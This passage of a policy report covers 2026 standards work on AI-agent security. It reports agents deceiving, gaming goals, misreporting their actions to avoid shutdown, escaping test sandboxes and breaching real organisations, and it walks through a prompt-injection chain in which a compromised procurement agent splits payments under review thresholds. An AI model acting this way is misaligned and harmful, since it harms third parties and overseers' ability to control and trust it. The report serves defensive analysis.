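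The rules of the request made hard evidence even less likely. NIST posts comments on a public website without redacting them, and it told respondents to leave out confidential business information. A company that reported losing customer data to a hijacked agent would therefore have disclosed the loss to its customers and competitors too. CAISI did ask for case studies, but none of its 24 questions was about how many attacks a respondent had suffered. In the closest question, which was not a priority question, CAISI asked whether agents are widely deployed on the open internet and how anyone could track their traffic there.

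The replies therefore couldn't supply the share of messages that are attacks, the number missing from the earlier estimate of hijacking risk. They are more useful for observations such as the OpenID Foundation's that employees were sharing passwords. A team testing models for prompt injection would not have found this, because testers set up the accounts themselves.

### The AI Agent Standards Initiative

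CAISI announced the AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026, while the request was still open. It has three parts, according to NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*:

- helping industry develop standards for agents, and American leadership in international standards bodies;
- supporting open-source protocols that a community of developers maintains;
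- research into the security and identity of agents.

The main concern is interoperability, the ability of products from different makers to work together. An agent that books travel has to deal with airlines, hotels and a company's accounts department. Without common protocols, its developer has to write a separate connection for each. Common protocols also affect security, because thousands of products can share the same protection or the same gap, depending on whether the protocol requires every tool to check whom an agent is acting for.

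NIST wants industry to lead the writing of the standards, so its own role is mostly to bring companies together and fund or carry out research. This is the usual American approach, and one advantage is that companies tend to use standards they helped write. But it may delay requirements that companies dislike, such as checks that make their products slower or harder to set up.

The initiative launched without a standard of its own. NIST promised research, guidelines and other products in the following months, and directed potential contributors to the request for information and its paper on agent identity. CAISI also planned listening sessions, starting in April, on what keeps particular sectors from adopting agents. The Associated Press's November report that CAISI had stopped publishing its research raises doubts about the promised output, though NIST's Information Technology Laboratory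 and the National Science Foundation are also partners in the initiative.

### Giving agents an identity

*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project on agents and invited comments from 5 February to 2 April. It came from NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example security systems from commercial products and publishes instructions for copying them.

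Authentication and authorisation both depend on an earlier step, identification, which gives an agent its own name so that a system can tell it apart from people and other agents. An agent that uses a borrowed password fails at this step because the system can't tell it apart from the person who lent the password.

#### Lending access without lending a password

The usual alternative is OAuth, a standard that many websites already use to let one service act for a user at another. With the email assistant it would work roughly like this:

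1. The assistant's developer registers it with the mail service, which gives it an identity of its own.
2. The user logs in to the mail service directly, so the assistant never sees the password.
3. The mail service asks the user whether the assistant may read messages, and the user agrees.
4. The mail service issues a token, a piece of data that the assistant has to present with each request. The token allows reading only and expires after a short time.
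5. If the user changes their mind, the mail service stops accepting the assistant's tokens, and the user's password stays the same.

OAuth is one of several existing standards that Booth and colleagues are considering. MCP, the protocol through which agents connect to tools, already uses it. The others do different jobs:

| Standard | What it would do for an agent |
|---|---|
| OpenID Connect | Confirm who the user or agent is, on top of OAuth |
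| SPIFFE and SPIRE | Give running programs cryptographic identities, so that they need no passwords |
| SCIM | Create, update and cancel agents' accounts across many systems |
| Next Generation Access Control | Set access rules based on attributes of users and data, and update them when something happens |

These standards were designed for people and conventional programs, and some of the paper's questions show where they may not fit agents. A developer normally works out the least access a program needs by listing what it does. Nobody can make a complete list for an agent that chooses its own steps, so NIST asked how to establish least privilege when the necessary actions aren't fully predictable.

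Combining data raises another question. Suppose an employee may see how many people work in each department and how much each department spends on salaries. These figures are harmless for a department of 50, but if a department has only one person, an agent that combines them reveals that colleague's salary, even though the employee was entitled to make every request. A person could do the same, but an agent that routinely combines ten sources will do it more often and without detecting it.

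NIST also asked what reduces the damage after a prompt injection has succeeded, which suggests that it doesn't expect identity measures to prevent one, and they can't. If the user lets an assistant read mail, open files and send messages, a hijacked assistant can steal the files using a valid token and its own identity. With identity measures, the company could at least see which agent did it and cancel that agent's access.

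#### Old mistakes with new software

Fisher and Galluzzo, who co-wrote the paper, later drew on the comments for *Back to the Future*, a post on NIST's website. They argue that organisations are repeating mistakes that identity specialists have fought for decades, such as sharing passwords and giving agents access keys that stay valid for months or years, often stored in ordinary files that many people can read. Most such keys work for whoever holds them. If a thief finds a year-old log containing a key that never expires, the key still works, while a token that expired after 15 minutes is useless. A technique called DPoP goes further by tying a token to a secret that only the rightful holder has, so a thief who copies the token alone can't use it.

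Fisher and Galluzzo also warn against running an agent under a user's own account on that user's computer, which is how many people run coding assistants. The agent can then do anything the user can do, and the logs don't show which of them did what. They recommend a sandbox or another strictly limited environment for agents that have to run locally.

Fisher and Galluzzo are more sceptical of human approval than most official guidance is. They compare constant permission requests to a known attack in which someone with a stolen password sends the owner repeated login prompts until the owner approves one to make them stop. They point to approved "flight plans" as one possible answer. The user would approve a whole course of action in advance, and the agent would ask again only before departing from it. This resembles the design in which the model has to plan before it reads outside text, and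 has the same drawback.

One reader objected in a comment on the post that permissions limit what an agent can access but not what it does with that access. This is correct and is the project's main limit. An agent allowed to edit the customer database can enter wrong addresses without breaking an access rule. Identity standards have to work alongside other controls, such as caps on how many records an agent may change in an hour.

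#### Scope and progress

The project will start with agents inside organisations: office assistants, agents that analyse security data, and agents that develop and release software. Booth and colleagues left out external agents from untrusted sources for now. This makes the project manageable, because a company can register its own agents and decide how they log in. It also postpones a harder problem, which is that an online shop may be unable to tell a customer from the customer's shopping agent if the agent uses the customer's password. Fisher and Galluzzo report that the FIDO Alliance, which develops alternatives to passwords, has begun early work on credentials that would tie an agent to its user.

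The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to the programme note for Galluzzo's conference talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). That is several times the number of substantive comments on CAISI's request, though the two may have been counted differently. By November 2026 the NCCoE had published a summary of the comments and replaced the fixed comment period with continuous feedback. The project's page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still describes it as a potential project, with a draft description yet to come. The last step is the practice guide, with a working example from the NCCoE's laboratory.

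### Adapting the control catalogue

SP 800-53 is NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls, the individual measures that an organisation combines to build its protection. Each control has a code, such as AC-06 for least privilege, which is in the access control family. An overlay adapts the catalogue to a particular technology or situation. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* explains that this involves selecting the controls that matter, changing them where necessary, filling in values that the catalogue leaves open and adding advice on implementation. Most industry respondents asked for something very close to this, although NIST had already published its plan for AI overlays in August 2025, months before the request for information.

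The plan covers generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, multi-agent systems and the work of AI developers. According to ExecutiveGov, NIST's original paper gives an office copilot that creates calendar entries and does similar chores as an example of an agent. Multi-agent systems are listed separately because their agents coordinate with one another, so controls have to apply to what passes between agents as well as to each agent. Organisations don't have to use the overlays.

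#### Least privilege as an overlay control

So far NIST has shown detailed overlay text only for predictive AI, in an annotated outline for a workshop in January 2026. Its version of AC-06 still gives a good idea of the method. The wording of the control stays the same, and NIST (2026) adds an explanation of how it applies:

- The organisation gives users, services, models and data pipelines only the access they need for their part in the system.
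- The control applies to non-human identities, including AI agents, as well as to people.
- Training pipelines, services that run the model and monitoring agents should have their own identities and not share one, and each account should reach only specific data and computing resources.
- The organisation should expect these permissions to change over the system's life.

The entry also records that least privilege is already in NIST's standard set of controls for systems of moderate importance, and links it to the relevant attacks in NIST's taxonomy of adversarial machine learning. An organisation can therefore see why the control is included and whether it should already be in place.

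Applied to an office copilot, the same method might give the copilot its own account and let it create entries in the calendar of the employee it works for, but show it only when colleagues are free. Somebody would have to review its permissions before the company connected it to a travel agency. In a multi-agent version, the copilot would pass the booking to a separate travel-booking agent, which would receive the dates and the budget but have no access to the calendar. A malicious hotel website that hijacked the booking agent therefore couldn't read the employee's appointments. This example is hypothetical, since NIST's text on agents doesn't exist yet.

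#### A control that doesn't carry over

In its January outline, NIST works out 11 controls without changing any of the catalogue's requirements. It adds explanation to all 11 and suggests a value for one, the frequency of vulnerability scans. So for predictive AI, the respondents who wanted to extend the old frameworks seem to be right.

Agents will be harder to cover, as one control in the outline shows. SI-03(08) deals with detecting unauthorised commands ("SI" stands for "System and Information Integrity"). Its explanation recommends that software check incoming data for system commands, "much in the way that SQL injection attacks are identified". That is reasonable advice for a model that predicts when a machine will break down, because temperature readings shouldn't contain any commands. It would be bad advice for an email assistant, for the reasons Britain's National Cyber Security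 Centre gave when it warned against treating prompt injection like SQL injection.

NIST can avoid the mistake by keeping the aim of the control and replacing the technique. The software would check the commands that the assistant issues after reading emails, instead of searching the emails for commands. But NIST would have to rewrite the advice on each control for agents. If it copied the explanation from the predictive AI volume, organisations could comply with the control without being any safer.

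The overlays are also written for organisations that already have a security programme and have put in place NIST's controls for systems of moderate importance. NIST has asked whether this is the right starting point and may change it. In their current form, the overlays would suit a bank or a government agency much better than the many people who installed OpenClaw at home, or a ten-person firm unfamiliar with SP 800-53.

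#### Delays

The timetable has slipped at least twice. NIST first aimed to issue a public draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. In January 2026 it set a new target of April to June 2026 for the introductory volume and the one on predictive AI. NIST plans to release the volume on agents last, covering single-agent and multi-agent systems in one volume. It expected to finish the series in 2027 if it had the resources.

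On 20 October 2026 NIST renamed the project to comply with the president's order on super intelligence. The project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, announces the new name but no public draft of any volume. Its latest overlay text was still the January outline for predictive AI.

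## May 2026: the joint guidance of six cyber security agencies

Six national cyber security agencies issued finished guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, before NIST had published a control overlay for agents. The Australian Signals Directorate led the work, joined by CISA and the NSA from the United States and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and Britain. The five countries make up the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. The NSA (2026) announced the guidance on 30 April 2026 and CISA (2026) on 1 May, the date that commentators generally use. The guidance has 30 pages and over 100 recommendations, according to a law firm's summary, Mondaq's *Multi Agency Guidance On Securing Agentic AI Systems*.

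### Readers and central advice

The guidance is for governments, industry and operators of critical infrastructure such as power and water supply. It covers attacks on agents built on language models and harm that these agents cause without an attacker.

The agencies' central advice is that organisations should never give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They also suggest asking whether a repetitive task needs an agent at all.

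The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners don't define "low-risk". They write in the introduction that organisations should use agents only for low-risk tasks, but in the conclusion that organisations should begin with such tasks. Their deployment advice also explains how to widen an agent's access and autonomy in phases. A company whose agent writes meeting notes could let it handle invoices next year under the conclusion, but not under the introduction. TechInformed reported that organisations should start with low-risk tasks before expanding, while ITPro's *Five Eyes agencies sound alarm over risky agentic AI deployments* gave the stricter version.

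### The five categories of risk

The agencies sort the risks into five categories and illustrate each with an invented scenario.

#### Privilege

An agent's permissions limit the harm it can do, whoever controls it. The agencies use "privilege compromise" for any case in which an agent ends up with more access than its job needs, even if nobody attacked it. For example, an administrator might add an agent to the "finance staff" group so that it can read one budget, and the agent would also inherit the group's right to approve invoices. The related term "scope creep" covers permissions that are broader than the task, such as those of a calendar bot that can see everybody's meetings. The third threat is a confused deputy. One agent's excess access can also put other agents at risk, because an agent that fully trusts an over-privileged one is exposed to its mistakes.

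The last threat is identity spoofing. Agents identify themselves to other systems with secret keys or tokens, which attackers can steal if an organisation never changes them, shares them between agents or stores them badly. Software that detects intruders by learning normal behaviour may then miss the thief, who can start by doing what the real agent does every day.

#### Design and configuration

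These risks come from decisions people make before the agent starts work. The agencies name outside components with excessive rights, permissions checked only at start-up, weak separation between agents, and incomplete or outdated lists of what an agent may use.

A permission check made only at start-up can miss later changes. Suppose a system checks in the morning whether an agent may change customer accounts, stores the answer "yes" and reuses it all day. If an administrator withdraws the permission at noon, the agent keeps it until somebody restarts the system. In the agencies' scenario, a customer support agent works this way, and the organisation has added an outside scheduling component without reviewing that component's rights. An attacker who compromises the component can use the stored permissions to reach sensitive account functions. Because the organisation hasn't separated its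 agents properly, the attacker then moves on to those that handle billing and refunds.

This scenario also involves excessive privileges. The categories describe causes that tend to occur together, so an incident will often fit more than one, but an organisation can still use them to look for weaknesses.

#### Behaviour

The agencies divide this category into goal misalignment, deception, emergent capabilities and malicious exploitation. Goal misalignment includes specification gaming, misread instructions and over-optimisation, in which an agent takes extreme steps towards a goal because nobody has enforced limits. Emergent capabilities are abilities that the designers didn't foresee. An agent may combine harmless tools in an unexpected order, for instance by using a search tool to find a password in an old document and then a login tool to try it.

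Malicious exploitation covers prompt injection, jailbreaks, data poisoning and inputs crafted to make the model misclassify something. An attacker who succeeds can use the agent much like a corrupt employee, because it has legitimate access and otherwise appears to work normally.

In the scenario for this category, an organisation gives an update agent permission to write anywhere on company devices. A malicious insider asks it to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, and deleting the logs destroys evidence. The example fits the category poorly, because the agent did what a user asked. The organisation's mistake was to let the agent delete logs without checking whether that user was allowed to delete them, which is a privilege problem.

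#### Structure

Structural risks come from the connections between agents, tools and the outside world. In the agencies' scenario, a small flaw in coordination makes agents replan repeatedly and pass unclear subtasks to each other until the system runs short of resources. If every agent that received an unclear task split it into three and passed those on, one task would become 729 after six rounds. In the scenario, some agents then fail and invent results, which others accept as true. Under these conditions, an agent picks a malicious tool, whose instructions spread to a second agent and give access to sensitive documents.

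The sub-threats are:

- Overload. An attacker can deliberately exhaust a system's computing power, memory or calls to paid services, which the agencies call a sponge attack.
- Tool choice. Models pick tools partly by their descriptions and choose persuasively worded ones more often, so the author of a malicious tool can attract agents by advertising it well.
- Squatting. An attacker publishes a tool or agent under a legitimate name, or one very like it, and waits for somebody to connect to it by mistake.
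- Concentrated data. An agent system may hold users' requests, company documents and access keys in one place, which makes it an attractive target.
- Rogue agents. The agencies mainly mean an agent that an attacker has compromised and that misleads the others, not one that escapes control by itself.
- Insecure communication. An attacker may read, alter, forge or resend messages between agents.

#### Accountability

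When several agents share a task, it can be hard to find out which of them caused a mistake. Suppose a search agent finds last year's price list, a planning agent assumes it is current, and a third agent pays a supplier too little. Each agent's log shows a reasonable step. The agencies describe a similar scenario in which several agents together approve a payment or update a record wrongly.

Investigators can't simply rerun the task, because identical instructions may produce different actions. Logs can be very long and repetitive, and some tools act outside the part of the system that the organisation monitors. The agencies also put inaccuracy in this category. A model may fill a gap in its knowledge with a plausible invention. Even when it has the right documents, it may rely on what it learned in training without indicating this.

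### The procurement agent, step by step

The scenario for privilege risks is the most detailed of the five. An organisation lets an agent approve purchases and correspond with suppliers, and an attacker ends up approving payments. The organisation has a chance to stop the attack at each step.

1. To reduce friction, the organisation gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. Least privilege would break the chain here, because an agent that compares offers has to read contracts but not change them. The agencies also recommend dividing the work between roles such as "Reader" and "Actuator". The agent that reads suppliers' emails then can't make payments.
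2. The organisation checks the agent's permissions once, when it deploys the agent. A central service that checks every request would apply any later restrictions immediately. Access that expires when a job ends has a similar effect.
3. Other agents come to rely on the procurement agent and stop questioning its output. An accounting agent might pay whatever the procurement agent has approved. Encrypting the messages between them doesn't help, because the messages are genuine. The accounting agent would have to check important facts against another source, such as the signed contract and the delivery record.
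4. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses. The agencies don't say which, but it could be a currency converter. The converter returns an exchange rate along with some instructions, and the model may follow them with all of the agent's rights. Using only approved tools, and re-checking their versions regularly, makes this less likely. The organisation can also have software reject any reply from the converter that isn't a number.
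5. Through carefully worded requests, the attacker changes contracts and approves payments. No alert goes off because the agent is allowed to do both. Human approval would stop the payments, provided the designers, and not the agent, decide which ones need it. A simple threshold isn't enough. If staff review only payments above $10,000, the attacker can make 50 payments of $9,900 and take $495,000, so the organisation also needs a limit on the daily total.
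6. The logs show a trusted agent approving payments, so nobody investigates for some time. Logs that include the tools' replies would show the converter's strange message. The agencies also recommend independent monitoring systems and an environment in which agents can't alter the logs.

Checking every request, the control in step 2, gives little protection if the central service verifies only that the procurement agent may approve payments, because the agent still has that permission. The agencies recommend that an agent prove its identity cryptographically before each privileged action. This stops a thief with an old key, but here the real agent makes the request. Narrow rights and human approval work even if an attacker has complete control of the agent, so an organisation with limited time should start with those two.

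### Recommendations

The agencies arrange their advice by stage and name the main readers of each part.

| Stage | Main readers | Examples of the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Developers | Rank the instructions an agent receives, build in points where people can intervene, give each agent its own cryptographic identity, use several layers of defence |
| Development | Developers and vendors | Test agents in simulated environments, filter inputs, keep a register of approved components, make it possible to return to an earlier version |
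| Deployment | Vendors and operators | Model the threats, name the people responsible, expand access gradually, isolate risky agents, make agents stop and ask when they are uncertain |
| Operation | Vendors and operators | Monitor tool calls and decisions, require approval for high-impact actions, check outputs, test whether agents can get round safeguards |

Developers know how to carry out some of the recommendations much better than others. Temporary credentials are routine, but it is much less clear how a company would score an agent's "reputation" or use interpretability tools (methods for studying what happens inside a model) to explain the agent's decisions. The agencies don't rank the recommendations, so a small organisation could spend its effort on reputation scores while its agents still share a password.

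The agencies suggest requiring several agents to agree on actions with moderate stakes, and adding a human when the stakes are high. Agreement between agents offers less protection when they tend to make the same mistakes. If three agents each wrongly approve a malicious request 5% of the time and their errors are independent, all three will approve it in one case in 8,000. If they run on the same model and read the same text, their errors will tend to coincide, and the rate could be close to 5%. Using different models helps, but the 2025 hijacking competition showed that attacks which beat a robust model often beat others too.

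The agencies also want agents to consider how trustworthy each data source is. This is in tension with the British centre's own article on prompt injection, since a model can't reliably keep instructions and data apart. The agencies are more cautious about input filters, which they say can only partially reduce the common risks.

For the longer term, the agencies ask organisations to share information about attacks and develop better tests. They also recommend System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a safety method developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that looks for dangerous interactions as well as broken parts. For example, a refund agent and a billing agent might each work correctly, but if each treats the other's entries as errors, they could keep reversing the same payment. Testing the agents separately wouldn't reveal this. A related method, Causal Analysis using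 System Theory (CAST), helps investigators find the underlying causes of an incident.

#### Appendix A

A one-page appendix lists what an organisation should have in place before it uses agents. Most of it is standard security practice: strong authentication, encryption, sandboxes, least privilege, limits on how often a program may make requests, and credentials that expire when the job is done. Organisations should also manage the risks of outside software and regularly test their incident response plans. Message checks should confirm that a message is recent as well as unaltered, because an attacker could otherwise record a genuine "payment approved" message and send it again the next day.

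The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) describes these as relatively mature practices. Most of them are, but two are harder to follow. The agencies say that organisations should design systems to detect "deception indicators", but don't explain what those are. They also say that systems should include only components that the owner fully understands. Taken literally, that would rule out the language model, since the agencies describe agents' decisions as opaque. The requirement makes more sense if it means that the owner knows what each component can access and what it can trigger.

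### Agent security as ordinary cyber security

The agencies advise organisations to handle agents within their existing security programmes rather than as a separate discipline. They reason that AI systems are IT systems, which run on ordinary hardware and software, use networks and face many of the same attacks. As organisations build AI into more of their work, AI problems also become harder to separate from IT problems. Most industry replies to the US request for information took the same position.

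The procurement scenario supports them. Its main controls, narrow permissions and human approval of payments, are older than language models, and a company that already had them for its staff could extend them to an agent. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) likewise warned, in separate guidance on using AI for defence published the same month, that AI does not replace strong security fundamentals.

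Australia has applied the idea to its Information Security Manual, the government's general set of security controls. According to IDM's *From Securing AI to using AI for Cyber Defence*, the December 2025 edition added requirements on matters such as permissions, output filtering and limits on AI systems' resource use. The March 2026 edition made boards or executive committees accountable for AI, and the June edition took AI further into everyday security operations and software development.

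The analyst firm Forrester disagrees. Its *Five Eyes Cybersecurity Agencies’ Careful Agentic AI Adoption Guidance Operationalized By AEGIS* claims that existing frameworks are not sufficient for agents that act autonomously and make decisions that are hard to audit or reverse. Forrester presents the joint guidance as a response to the same problem and offers its own framework, AEGIS, with 39 controls. It has a commercial interest in this view and overstates how far the agencies share it. The agencies do accept part of the criticism, writing that governance designed for people doesn't always work for agents and that security tools for agents have gaps.

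### What the agencies offer as evidence

The guidance contains no test results and describes no real incidents. Its five scenarios are all illustrations, and it gives no references for its claims about how agents behave. The reading list at the end is mostly other guidance, standards and catalogues of threats.

Outside evidence supports the guidance's warnings about prompt injection, the supply chain and identity better than some of its other claims. The hijacking tests support the warning about prompt injection, the malicious plug-ins for OpenClaw support the one about the supply chain, and the OpenID Foundation's report of shared passwords supports the one about identity.

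The scenarios show how several weaknesses can combine, and a reader can check whether each step is plausible. But they can't show that the procurement attack is more likely than, say, an employee approving a fake invoice. ITPro compared the guidance with a real case at the start-up PocketOS, where an AI agent deleted the company's production database in nine seconds. The agent had too much power and too little supervision, but the case didn't involve the kind of chain of compromised agents that the agencies describe.

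The agencies write that the results of current security evaluations may vary with small changes in wording and only partly reflect real use, which makes reliable validation "nearly impossible". This supports their caution, but it also means that an organisation that follows all the advice may be unable to measure how much safer it has become.

### Deception and specification gaming

The agencies treat deception and specification gaming as security risks, and CAISI's request for information had also treated harm from uncompromised models as one. The agencies give the example of an agent that switches off security updates to keep a server running. An attacker can exploit the resulting vulnerability as easily as one created by another attacker.

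The agencies write that some AI systems have shown a capacity for strategic deception, meaning that they give false information or hide their abilities and intentions. An agent might misreport its actions to avoid being shut down, or conceal a vulnerability it has found. Agents may also behave differently during an evaluation. The agencies suggest this happens because developers optimise agents for important tests and the agents adapt to the situation they seem to be in.

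These are the most serious claims in the guidance and the ones that most need references. Researchers have published experiments on such behaviour, and citing one would have shown which models behaved this way and under what conditions. Without such a citation, a reader can't tell whether deception is a rare laboratory result or something to expect from an office assistant.

The agencies recommend comparing an agent's reports with independent logs and varying the timing and conditions of tests. Both measures help whether or not the agent is being deceptive. If an update agent reports that it has patched 200 computers and the inventory shows 180, the company has to find the other 20 whether the agent lied, invented the number or misread a file. Varying the tests helps because good results under familiar conditions alone are a poor guide to an agent's later behaviour.

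A real case of specification gaming became public in August 2026. According to the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), which commented on a report by ABC News, an AI assistant had changed an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't undo this. The agency linked the incident to the guidance's section on goal misalignment and has since issued an alert, *Risks of AI misalignment to Australian organisations*.

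### Is "low-risk only" practical?

Critics can object that the rule excludes the uses that make agents worth having. The security company Xage comes close to making this objection in *Before AI Agents Capture the Keys to the Enterprise*, which promotes its products as a way to follow the guidance. It calls the potential value of agents "simply too large to ignore" and cites an estimate by the consultancy Capgemini of up to $450 billion by 2028. Capgemini expects companies to gain this value by using agents in high-impact work. If that's right, a company that restricts its agents to calendar entries and meeting notes gives up most of the benefit.

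The rule may also have come too late. The agencies say at the start of their guidance that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence and support mission-critical functions, which are not low-risk tasks. They don't tell organisations that already use agents this way whether to withdraw them. Singapore's Cyber Security Agency, which published its final guidance a month later, took such uses for granted and gave client onboarding and fraud detection as examples.

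The agencies say nobody can yet check how safe these uses are. They expect agents to behave unexpectedly until security practices, tests and standards have matured, and they want organisations to put resilience and the ability to reverse actions ahead of efficiency. For example, if an agent saved a company $200,000 a year but had a 2% annual chance of causing a $20 million loss, the expected annual loss would be $400,000 and the company would be worse off. At a 0.2% chance, the expected loss would be $40,000 and the agent would be a good investment. Current tests can't reliably show which probability is closer to the truth, and Capgemini's estimate of revenue and savings doesn't help with this either.

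The agencies therefore have a good argument for caution, but "low-risk task" is a poor way to express it. Booking a gym class would count as low-risk on almost any definition, yet the assistant still harmed another customer. The danger came from what the agent could change. Conversely, an agent that drafts replies to insurance claims handles a sensitive subject but may do little damage if it can see only one claim at a time and a member of staff sends every reply. An organisation would do better to ask what the agent could do at worst, and whether anyone could stop or reverse it.

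Britain's National Cyber Security Centre moved in this direction two weeks after the joint guidance, in a post dated 15 May, *Thinking carefully before adopting agentic AI* (2026). According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, the centre told organisations that an agent isn't ready for deployment if they can't understand, monitor or contain its actions. It asked them to decide beforehand who owns the system, who approves its access and who can stop it. It also encouraged "responsible, thoughtful, and scalable adoption", which is hard to reconcile with permanently limiting agents to low-risk tasks.

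Lawyers and analysts have mostly treated the guidance as something to adapt. Mondaq's summary advises companies to consider the recommendations alongside business priorities, the pace of innovation and their tolerance for risk. Forrester calls the cautious approach thoughtful and pragmatic, and expects organisations well beyond government and critical infrastructure to adopt it.

### Later versions and follow-ups

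The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) returned to the guidance on 24 July 2026, after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. It still gave organisations the more permissive version of the rule, telling them to start with clearly defined, lower-risk uses "before expanding autonomy, privileges and operational scope". In its August comment on the gym booking, it gave individuals the strict version and told them to restrict agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

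Canada's web edition, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), also keeps the word "only". The centre issued it on 21 July and last changed it on 10 September. Its wording differs slightly from the Australian edition's, for instance in saying that organisations should adopt agents "cautiously" rather than "with security in mind".

Newer advice concentrates on the software around the model. *ASD releases new guidance on the agentic AI harnesses* announced the Australian agency's guidance on the harness, its term for the software that handles planning, tools and the checking of results. The agency now considers prompt injection unfixable and urges organisations to put controls in the harness, according to iTnews' *ASD says prompt injection in AI cannot be fixed*. In Britain, the National Cyber Security Centre published interim advice on 20 August that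 recommends sandboxes, human oversight and tightly controlled access. The centre is still developing formal guidance to replace the interim advice, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*.

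## July to December 2026: agent incidents and the official response

Between July and October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta acknowledged that agents they were testing had got into the systems of real organisations. As far as the published accounts show, nobody had hijacked the agents. CAISI's request for information and the six agencies' joint guidance had both identified harm without an attacker as a risk. On 16 October, CAISI, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for dealing with this risk.

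### The incidents

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July during a test of their hacking ability. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated at OpenAI's invitation. It reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR found that they seemed to be trying to learn how the test's scoring worked rather than to steal the answers.

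On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests going back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). Anthropic mainly blamed failures in its operations and in the software around the models. A misunderstanding with its testing partner had left the test machines connected to the internet, although the models' instructions described an offline simulation.

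*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes another Anthropic case, which involved no hacking. A model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and used that instead, submitting 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised.

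Most of the remaining dates come from *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a 3 December opinion article in TechRadar by the chief operating officer of the security company Mitiga. Johnson cites an NPR report of 8 August for Meta's case.

| Developer | Affected party | Known dates |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hugging Face | Attack on 11–13 July, traced to OpenAI's agents on 20 July |
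| OpenAI | Services Australia, through its Medicare (public health insurance) portal | OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after the breach |
| Anthropic | Three organisations; a malicious software package also ran on 15 systems | Tests from April, disclosed on 30 July |
| Anthropic | US State Department | Applications in May and August, disclosed in October |
| Anthropic | Philadelphia police, who received a fabricated tip | Sent on 18 July, undetected for 72 days |
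| Google | Three companies | Breach in May, confirmed about four months later |
| Meta | One outside company | In the press by 8 August |

Nobody has a reliable total of these incidents. Mitiga's executive counts roughly 30 accounts that the four companies disclosed, but his own tally is more than 80, and he says that about half reached an outside party. CyberScoop's *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (2026) reports that two US senators cited revelations that hundreds and possibly "tens of thousands" of such incidents may have gone unnoticed at OpenAI for months. These sources probably count incidents differently, since 700 agents taking part in one attack could be counted as one incident or 700.

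### Were the agencies responding to the summer?

Press coverage treats the October document as a response to these events. Johnson describes the summer's escapes and then quotes the agencies' remark that "these incidents" highlight the importance of traditional cyber security, so the remark seems to refer to Hugging Face and the other cases. In the original, it follows a sentence about incidents that "might occur" during training and evaluation. The agencies name no actual incident in their introduction, and NSA (2026) names none in its press release of 20 October, which gives the growing use of the technology as the reason to prepare.

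Work on the subject had also begun before the summer. According to ExecutiveGov, NIST presents the document as progress on a recommendation in the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 and as a continuation of a workshop it held in May 2026. NIST's report on that workshop, published on 2 November, includes plans for a separate voluntary document on highly capable agents that exceed their task during training and evaluation, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. This description closely matches the document NIST had released two weeks earlier, so NIST probably planned that document as part of the workshop's follow-up.

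The summer's incidents very likely influenced the text, though the agencies don't make the connection themselves. They write that incidents "highlight" something, which would be an odd verb for purely hypothetical ones, and they tell developers to expect that agents "will frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities".

### What counts as a control incident

The definition by NIST, NSA and CISA has four parts:

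- One or more agents take significant actions.
- The actions are uninstructed, meaning that neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed the agent to take them.
- The actions compromise policies, controls or security measures, which may be explicit or implicit.
- The operator imposed those limits to define the task or to ensure human oversight.

A control incident can happen during development, evaluation or use, and it doesn't have to affect anyone outside the organisation. A near-miss is an event that falls short of a control incident but carries a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

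The word "implicit" is needed for cases like the visa applications. A developer that gives its model a practice form may not think to forbid use of the real one, but the task implies that limit.

The second part separates control incidents from hijacking. In a hijacking, the agent follows instructions from someone who should not be directing it, so the agencies treat actions caused by a prompt injection or a deliberately backdoored model as instructed. After a hijacking, investigators search the agent's input for the planted text. A control incident involves no planted text, so they have to examine the task, how the developer scored it and the gaps in the test environment.

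The agencies also compare the term with the legal definition of a cyber security incident, in which a system or its information is the target. In a control incident the AI system is the source. One event can be both, as these applications of the two definitions show:

| Event | Control incident? | Cyber security incident? |
|---|---|---|
| A planted email makes an assistant send out its user's files | No, because an attacker instructed it | Yes |
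| Agents in a test break into Hugging Face | Yes | Yes |
| A test model files visa applications on a live government site | Yes | Doubtful, since the department's systems were not compromised |
| A test environment turns out to have an open internet connection that no agent has used | No, but probably a near-miss | Probably not |

Anthropic's misconfigured tests fit the definition less well. If a tester tells a model to attack the machines it can reach, and one of them belongs to a stranger, the tester did in a sense direct the attack. The agencies probably want to include such cases, because their examples of control incidents include exploiting a misconfiguration "introduced by human error". But calling the action uninstructed emphasizes the agent's behavior, when the simpler remedy may be to check the network connection.

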